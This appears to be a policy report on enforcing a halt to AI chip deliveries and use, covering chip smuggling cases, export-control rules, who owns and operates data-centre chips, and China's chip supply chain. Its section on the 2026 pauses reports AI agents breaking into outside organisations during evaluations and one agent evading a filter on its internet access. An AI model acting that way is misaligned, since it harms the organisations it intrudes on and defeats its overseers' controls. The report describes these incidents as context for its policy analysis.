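The Supermicro case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on audits, because prosecutors allege that people inside the company helped the buyer deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff, who did carry out checks. The allegations against the three defendants have yet to be tested in court, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. If the allegations are true, someone other than the manufacturer must also verify its deliveries.

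The dollar figures can't simply be added up to estimate the total, because they include attempted exports and servers that may never have reached China, and they leave out undetected shipments.

### The Megaspeed case

The Associated Press reports, from Singapore's company records, that the assets of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and that its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. Other young cloud companies also expanded quickly in those years, so rapid growth isn't evidence of smuggling. But a new company that buys so much hardware deserves close checking.

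The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales data by May 2025, and officials visited the company the following month. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments. The Justice Department then took over, and in November 2026 the two departments confirmed that the investigation was criminal.

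The main allegation, from a press investigation in October 2025, is that Megaspeed helped move around $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. No court has ruled on it. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, and in December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of such exports. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate with the American authorities and hired a US law firm to take an inventory of its chips. Singapore is also investigating. By early December American prosecutors had announced no charges against the company.

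Events after June 2025 are also disputed. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

If Nvidia is right, the government let the deliveries continue while it was investigating the customer. If it is wrong, Nvidia's list failed to stop sales to a company in the same group, or failed to stop other sellers from supplying it. Investigators could settle much of this with Nvidia's orders and the department's letters, neither of which is public. (Huang's resignation over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive is a separate matter and doesn't show where any chips went.)

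The census could also help if someone independent compares its serial numbers with Nvidia's and the assemblers' records. A complete match would be strong evidence against large-scale smuggling, but it wouldn't show who had used the chips remotely.

The investigators have been slow, whatever they eventually find. BIS listed Megaspeed roughly two years after the Commerce Department began looking into it, and by then the company had most of its hardware.

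### Would a delivery halt hold?

BIS has few people to check deliveries abroad. In 2025 it had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia, and about a dozen worldwide. These officers and their colleagues carry out roughly 1,500 checks a year on buyers of every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Congress raised the agency's budget for 2026 to about $235 million, which would buy fewer than 80 Blackwell racks.

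BIS has at least made chips a priority. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a "redoubled focus on enforcement", and the UAE has its own export control officer. But BIS will also receive many more licence applications under the November rule. A shortage of staff weakens the follow-up, when someone should visit the buyer to check that the servers are there. It doesn't weaken the licensing stage, because exporters that need a licence have to wait for it.

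A halt to all deliveries would be easier to enforce than today's controls in one respect. Smugglers now hide among many lawful sales, so officials have to work out which buyers are lying. If every delivery were illegal, any new rack in transit would be suspicious, whoever the buyer was. Officials could also concentrate on the plants where the racks are made. A 1.4-tonne rack that needs liquid cooling is hard to hide, although single GPUs are small and valuable enough to smuggle in ordinary freight.

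The chips already on their way to data centres would be the biggest difficulty. If the industry ships around 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, and a chip spends six weeks between the packaging plant and the data centre, about 4 million H100-equivalents are in assembly, storage or transit at any time. A halt order would have to freeze this stock on the first day, before distributors could sell it. If 1% disappeared, about 40,000 H100-equivalents would be lost. A registry of serial numbers would help most, but governments would need to build it before the halt.

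If deliveries were halted, smuggling on the scale of recent years would add little to the world's computing capacity. Even 140,000 H100s a year is about 0.4% of annual shipments at the current pace. But that many chips could make a great difference to a single developer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which made it one of the largest training clusters anywhere at the time. A halt could therefore stop nearly all growth in computing capacity without preventing one determined buyer from assembling a cluster of that size.

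Well-known American developers would struggle to do this. They need many thousands of chips in a few large buildings, and their suppliers, lenders and staff would notice. A state that helped its own companies would have a much better chance. Most chips smuggled in recent years went to China, whose government had little reason to enforce American law at its border. If China joined a halt, its customs officers could search for the same chips as everyone else's, which would probably do more to stop smuggling than any increase in BIS's staff. If China stayed out, the halt would make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive, so smugglers could profit more from each one.

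## Owners, operators and renters of AI chips

A halt on the use of AI chips has to cover the companies that control chips already running in data centres. Up to four companies may share that control: one owns the chips, another runs the building, a third supplies the electricity and a fourth trains the model.

### Four roles in one data centre

Three well-known American sites divide the roles differently:

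| Site | Owns the chips | Runs the building | Supplies the power | Trains models there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Indiana Michigan Power | Anthropic |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Crusoe, a data-centre builder | The Texas grid and gas turbines on site | OpenAI |
| Colossus, Memphis | SpaceX, partly with investors | SpaceX | The city utility and SpaceX's own gas turbines | SpaceXAI, the former xAI |

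Many data centres belong to landlords that own no AI chips. Digital Realty and Equinix, for example, rent out space with power and cooling, and their tenants bring the servers. This is also common in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 60 data-centre operators there and find that the largest tenant leases a fifth of the country's capacity. They put the total capacity of all data centres, including those not used for AI, at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China.

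### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, most of it in TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and those they rent abroad.

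SpaceXAI had roughly another 3%. That leaves about a fifth of the total for everyone else, mainly neoclouds. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data centres, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens of others. Some of the remaining chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support but companies mostly own. Such projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

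Orders to the five hyperscalers would therefore cover most of the world's capacity but miss about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is more than three times what OpenAI was using at the time, although it is spread over many owners.

Epoch AI counts a company as the owner if it controls the chips. Legal ownership can be more complicated, because investors may hold a share through a joint venture and lenders may hold the chips as security for a loan. The company in control could still obey an order to halt training, but more people would lose money, since a tenant that can't train may stop paying the rent that repays the loan.

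### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers had for research, training and serving users in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
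| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't easily tell how much of the parent company's capacity goes to frontier AI and how much to advertising, search or cloud customers.

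The OpenAI figure is firmer because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity rose about 17-fold over those two years while its power capacity rose less than tenfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world's total. An order to these five alone would cover nearly all frontier training outside China. However, the companies that rent chips to them would be left with idle chips, which they could rent to another developer unless the order covered them too.

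OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on large training runs would therefore still let OpenAI use most of its chips lawfully, including for the experiments that prepare for the next run.

### Halting Anthropic through its landlords

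Anthropic owns very little of its hardware, so a government could halt its training by ordering either Anthropic or the companies it rents from to stop. In 2025 it rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how dependent the company was on Amazon. By the end of 2025 Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier in Indiana, equal to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic was probably their only user, or nearly so. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably served Anthropic as well. Epoch AI concludes that the two sites gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is 42% to 59% of the median estimate of its total. (That total is less certain than OpenAI's because it rests on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.)

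If the government had told only Amazon to stop, Anthropic would have lost about half its capacity or more. It could have moved its most important run to Google's TPUs, although adapting a training program to another kind of chip takes time. Orders to both Amazon and Google would have stopped nearly all of Anthropic's computing. Orders to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would do the same to OpenAI.

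Ordering Anthropic itself to stop would be simpler than ordering its landlords to, since a single order would cover every site. The landlords could still act as a check by reporting whether the chips had stopped running. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI lack this check because the landlord and the developer belong to the same group and share an interest in continuing.

Orders to a developer might not reach every copy of its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through their own clouds. These sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its customers on chips that OpenAI may not control. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. This doesn't matter for a halt to training, but a halt to all use would have to include these cloud providers.

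### What each company can see and switch off

| Role | Can observe | Could stop training by | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which program runs on each chip, and for what purpose | Ending the program | Minutes |
| Chip owner or cloud company | The customer, the number of chips, their power draw and network traffic | Withdrawing access or shutting down servers | Minutes to hours |
| Building operator | Power and cooling in each hall, and who enters | Cutting power to a hall | Minutes, or hours for an orderly shutdown |
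| Power supplier | Demand at the site's meter | Disconnecting the site | Minutes, if the site has no power of its own |

Developers can stop a training run quickly without losing much work. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a file with the model's current weights and the other numbers needed to resume. If it saves one every half hour, stopping loses at most half an hour's work. The same file makes it easy to start again, possibly at another data centre, so whoever enforces a halt has to keep watching after the chips stop.

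Cloud companies know less about what their customers run. They often rent out whole servers, promise not to look inside and leave the customer to install its own software. But a large training run shows up in the power draw, which rises and falls every few seconds as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step. When chips serve users instead, the power draw follows demand, which changes more smoothly over the day.

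Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from serving customers. In this kind of training, a model produces many answers and a program scores them, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would for a customer. A cloud company could probably spot a conventional training run from outside, but might miss a reinforcement learning run. Inspectors would need the developer's records to be sure.

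Power suppliers have the least selective control, because they can cut off a whole site but not one customer in it. Many data centres also have batteries and diesel generators, though the diesel runs out within days without new deliveries. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Abilene and Colossus have gas turbines on site, so an order to cut their power would also have to cover their gas supply.

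Texas already requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to be able to shed load in a grid emergency. Many large data centres will therefore have equipment that lets their power be cut remotely, but the law allows its use only to protect the grid.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese AI developers also rent chips, often in South-East Asia. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) think Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there. They suspect Chinese firms also rent chips in the United States, but less often because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home.

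ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply of AI compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to domestic chips and remote access. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects remote access to reach a quarter of the country's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A quarter of ChinaTalk's figure would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

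Smuggling may have supplied about as much computing power as remote access. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Remote access is easier to stop because the chips stay in a known building and the owner can lock the customer out.

Press reports describe several of the rental deals:

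- ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani Cloud, a company founded in 2023, would own and run them, and another firm, Aivres, would supply the servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that the hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani had about $100 million worth at the time. It was unclear who was paying.
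- ByteDance also rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British neocloud. The customer on paper was a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, as Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports. Nscale's filings for its American share sale didn't mention ByteDance.
- Tencent is due to get access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, also through Nscale, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

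Nvidia vets its cloud partners and did not object to the Malaysian plan. Its spokesman said in March 2026 that the export rules let companies build clouds outside China "by design". That was the common understanding, based on BIS advice from 2009 that the agency reaffirmed in 2014 (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

### The data-centre control of November 2026

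The November rule ended that understanding for foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies and those from other arms-embargoed countries (the covered companies). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
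| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They could repeat the training of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, in 12 days. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ by the usual estimate, so the same chips would need more than two years. A covered company that stays under the limit can experiment and adapt existing models, but it can't train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time. Of the three deals above, the Norwegian one is about 6 times the limit, the Indonesian one 27 times and the Malaysian one 108 times.

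The limit applies to the capacity that covered companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Tencent and none to other covered companies stays below the limit.

BIS counts data centres together if they have a digital connection, share resources and work "as a unified whole". If a cloud company rents ByteDance 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Malaysia and balances work between them, the total is 800 and the cloud company needs a licence. A Chinese company might instead rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected clouds, but it would struggle to train one large model across them, and connecting them could lead BIS to count them together.

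#### Indirect customers and the older 50% test

The rule would still apply to Nscale despite Spring's Singapore address, because coverage depends on the ultimate parent. The rule also covers intermediaries, and customers who train models for a covered company. Under the interpretation in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre would need a licence if a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rented 1,000 H100s from it to train a model for Alibaba.

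Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exception for their foreign sites. Microsoft's exemption for shipping chips to Malaysia, for example, would not let it rent ByteDance more than the threshold amount there.

BIS also reads its older control, from 2023, as covering remote use if a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. If ByteDance rented 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site, it would be below the new threshold, but the older control would apply because it had more than half the capacity. This reading is hard on companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice, and the National Law Review published an article mocking the idea that the ban had been there all along.

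#### Customer records and the 90-day deadline

A supplier must get know-your-customer records from a foreign data centre. These records must identify each customer's direct and indirect owners, and the supplier must be able to show the records to BIS.

Katten advises data centres to write a ban on restricted use into their contracts, along with rights to audit customers, suspend them and terminate their contracts. These rights could also help in a wider halt, because a cloud company that already has the right to suspend a customer for legal reasons can act on the first day, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether it would owe damages.

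Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. Officials will review each application individually, so some existing deals may survive. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) observes that the rule doesn't explain how they will decide, or what happens to a data centre that applies and has no answer by the deadline. Operators that carry on without a licence face "future export restrictions". These would hurt a company that wants more Nvidia chips, but they wouldn't switch off the ones it already has.

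The rule has one exclusion, for systems that only recommend products or content. ByteDance could use it for TikTok's video feed, but not for anything that generates text or images. Even the use for the feed is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that appears to require a licence for recommendation systems after 90 days.

### Duties of cloud companies in the United States

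The data-centre control does not apply to chips in the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents 10,000 B200s in Virginia or an American developer that trains a model of any size domestically.

Sanctions law still bars domestic cloud companies from serving people and organisations on the government's sanctions lists. In May 2025, BIS also warned about cloud providers "wherever located" that train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, suppliers should treat this as a red flag for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the guidance, they should look into suspicious customers, but they don't have to identify every customer or report large training runs.

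In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed broader rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, and it appears never to have become binding.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, including domestic ones, renting enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's resources promptly. The governor vetoed it. A similar federal law would secure most of what a halt on chip use requires from cloud companies, which is that they know who these customers are and have a tested way to cut them off.

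Under the January 2026 policy, BIS licenses H200 exports to China only if the recipient rigorously screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American cloud providers have no equivalent duty for customers in the United States.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Its September post *Path to Astra* says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

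Anthropic described a narrower pause in its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber-security evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using the training environments it considered riskier. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run evaded a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The wording doesn't make clear whether training without tools could continue, though the Associated Press reported a pause in training the company's latest models.

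The companies rented their chips and made these decisions themselves, without the owners having to cut off their access. This is good evidence that a developer can stop a large run within days of deciding to, and restart it later. It also shows that a leading company will sometimes accept the disadvantage of stopping while some competitors continue.

It is weaker evidence about a compulsory halt. The August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, and the companies chose what to stop. They could give the idle chips other work, so a landlord's power readings might have changed little. The public had to rely on the companies' accounts of what they had paused. A government that ordered a halt would need its own access to the training records. It would also need to define training in advance, clearly enough to determine whether OpenAI's wording was sufficient.

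### Failure, resale and disposal

If no new chips arrived, the installed ones would slowly wear out. Meta published unusually detailed figures for its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each fault had permanently disabled a different chip, 1.3% would have failed in that period, or about 9% a year. At that rate, half the chips would still be working after seven years. The true failure rate is probably lower, because technicians can repair some chips or just restart them.

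Owners can get some chips repaired without Nvidia. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing H100s and A100s, although the United States had banned sales of both chips to China. Repairers can take parts from broken boards, so an owner with many chips could keep most of them running for years without new deliveries.

Owners usually retire chips before they fail. Cloud companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, and newer chips make better use of scarce electricity. By Epoch AI's figures for server power, a megawatt of GB200 systems does about three and a half times as much arithmetic as a megawatt of A100s, which came out in 2020. An owner who can't get a bigger grid connection therefore gains a lot by replacing old chips, which a halt on deliveries would prevent.

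Brokers and refurbishers often sell retired chips to smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses, usually for less demanding work. US export rules still apply to used chips, so a seller needs a licence to send an old H100 to China, but not to sell it within the United States. If a hyperscaler sells off a whole generation at once, the chips may pass from one owner that officials know well to hundreds of unfamiliar ones, which would make a later halt on their use harder to enforce.

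A chip registry also needs to record disposal. A recycler may shred a GPU for its metals, or resell it if it still works. If the registry relied on owners to report which chips had been scrapped, a smuggler could remove working chips from it by filing false reports. Instead, the recycler could scan each serial number and destroy the processor in front of a witness, which would cost little compared with the price of even an old H100.

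## China's own chip supply chain

China has companies at every stage from chip design to cloud computing, because its government has spent more than a decade and tens of billions of dollars trying to do without foreign suppliers. These companies will make only about 3% of the world's new AI computing capacity in 2026, and they still depend on foreign memory and chipmaking machines. Other governments can slow them down by withholding those inputs, but only the Chinese government could order them to stop.

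### The companies at each stage

| Stage | Main companies | Ties to the state | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon | Huawei says its employees own it; a state research institute has a stake in Cambricon | Huawei's newest chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100 |
| Foundry | SMIC | State companies and funds are the largest shareholders | Half the transistor density of TSMC's 3-nanometre process |
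| Memory | CXMT, XMC | Local governments and state funds backed both | About two generations behind in HBM |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | A state company controls JCET | Long experience, and access to most of the tools |
| Machines | Naura, AMEC, SMEE | City governments control Naura and SMEE; state investors hold stakes in AMEC | Good at etching and deposition, far behind in lithography |
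| Cloud | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | Privately owned | Buy Chinese chips but still want Nvidia's |

Huawei dominates Chinese AI chip design. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers have supplied the country with about 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, more than three-quarters of them Huawei's. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with 70,500, and Cambricon is third with 44,000. Alibaba and Baidu design chips and also buy them, as Google does.

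*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) credits the Chinese machine makers Naura and AMEC with substantial advances in etching, deposition and cleaning, but names lithography as the hardest gap to close. SMEE, the main Chinese lithography company, sells machines that print much coarser patterns than ASML's immersion scanners. According to udn, analysts consulted by the Wall Street Journal think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines, and the most pessimistic say 50.

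### Output in 2026

| Designer | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 | Chips, 2026 | H100-equivalents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 800,000 | 530,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Cambricon | 110,000 | 29,000 | 500,000 (target) | 130,000 at most, unless its new chip is much faster |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | Not estimated here | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| World | | More than 10 million | | A little over 30 million |

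The Huawei and Nvidia figures are Epoch AI's median estimates. The world total for 2026 is a rougher estimate. It adds about 6 million for Google and about 2 million for AMD and Amazon to Nvidia's 23 million, assuming that Google's fourth quarter matches its third and that AMD and Amazon continue at their late-2025 pace. Huawei's share of that total is just under 3%, and Cambricon's is at most about 0.4%.

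Cambricon will probably miss its target of 500,000 chips. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that the company would have to compete for SMIC's limited capacity. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, equals about a quarter of an H100. The target includes at most 300,000 of the 590 and its successor, the 690, according to Epoch AI, and the rest are weaker chips.

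H100-equivalents probably overstate the Chinese chips' performance, because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and leaves more of the hardware idle. The AI developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei plans to link 8,192 this year, though distant chips in that larger system will have to share slower connections.

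### Memory and yield

Huawei's product range in 2026 follows from the memory it can get. By Epoch AI's estimate, its 1.5 million chips divide like this:

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
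| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips use the same logic dies. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing users' prompts. This takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory read, so slow memory matters less. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which can also train models and write replies.

About 43% of Huawei's capacity this year therefore comes from chips with foreign HBM, and only 14% from chips with Chinese HBM. The smuggling figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The stockpile should run out this year, and from 2027 Huawei will need CXMT to replace it. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reports that CXMT has already postponed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026.

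SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of HBM would raise that share to about 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

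Yield, the share of dies that work, is the other large problem. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of SMIC's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, come out good. By the defect formula for foundries, that implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which would ruin most AI dies:

| Die | Area | Share that work | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | About 320 |
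| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | About 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | About 14 |

This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies for the 950. Each chip is smaller, but Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights doubted that SMIC's newest process, N+3, would be viable for data-centre chips. That now looks too pessimistic, since Huawei is making the 950 on N+3, but SMIC's yields aren't public.

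People close to the industry disagree about whether memory or SMIC is the tighter limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint from 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI points to HBM, and the wafer figures support its view. At 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, this year's 950s need about 3,600 wafers a month. If only a tenth of the dies worked, the chips would still need only roughly 13,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. However, SMIC also uses that capacity for phone chips and other companies' AI chips, and not all of it can run N+3, so Liang may be right for designers with less influence than Huawei.

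### The foreign inputs that remain

Besides HBM, China needs ASML's scanners, the American and Japanese machines already in its factories, spare parts for all of them, and Japanese photoresist. Huawei also got many of the 910C's logic dies from TSMC through Sophgo. SMIC will have to make the replacements for those dies.

Export controls mostly don't cover packaging tools. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into a given area without EUV. This requires machines that join two dies directly, copper to copper. The leading makers, Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, can still sell these machines to China. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. A ban would have little effect on Huawei's output soon, since the first AI chip with stacked logic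 isn't due until 2030, but it could delay that chip.

### Beijing's powers over chipmakers and buyers

Beijing can give orders to SMIC, CXMT and the machine makers through their state shareholders, and it chooses which factories get subsidies. It also has influence over Huawei and the cloud companies, regardless of ownership, because they need official approval for data centres, power, imports and many of their services. Chinese courts are also very unlikely to protect a company that defies the central government on national security.

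Officials apply much of this pressure without publishing rules, by calling companies in and telling them what to buy. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. According to udn, he and other senior officials had taken offence when Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Regulators then privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, while publicly raising security concerns about its chips.

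These instructions have worked quickly. In August 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Beijing told companies to stop buying them, which left about 700,000 promised chips without buyers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia stopped production, and finished dies sat unused at Amkor. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had also barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding and told projects less than 30% complete to remove any already installed.

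### The H200, from approval to withdrawal

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. China's National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted. The agencies considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200.

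Besides capping volume, the American rule of January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, which meant importing them from Taiwan first and paying a 25% tariff. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Beijing then let in very few of these chips. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to serve users. Several internet companies have since received about 10,000 each. By November about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The stored chips have as much computing power as all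 the chips Huawei will make in eight months.

On 17 November Colette Kress of Nvidia said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the three months to 25 October. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of about $25,600 a chip, that would pay for some 94,000 chips, far fewer than the number in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded the sales of some of the others in an earlier quarter or not recorded them yet, or the sources' figure for Hong Kong may be too high.

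The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Kress gave no reason for the decision. Nvidia was under heavy pressure from Congress, and the Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access the day before. But stopping probably cost Nvidia little. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

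### Do export controls weaken the Chinese chain or speed it up?

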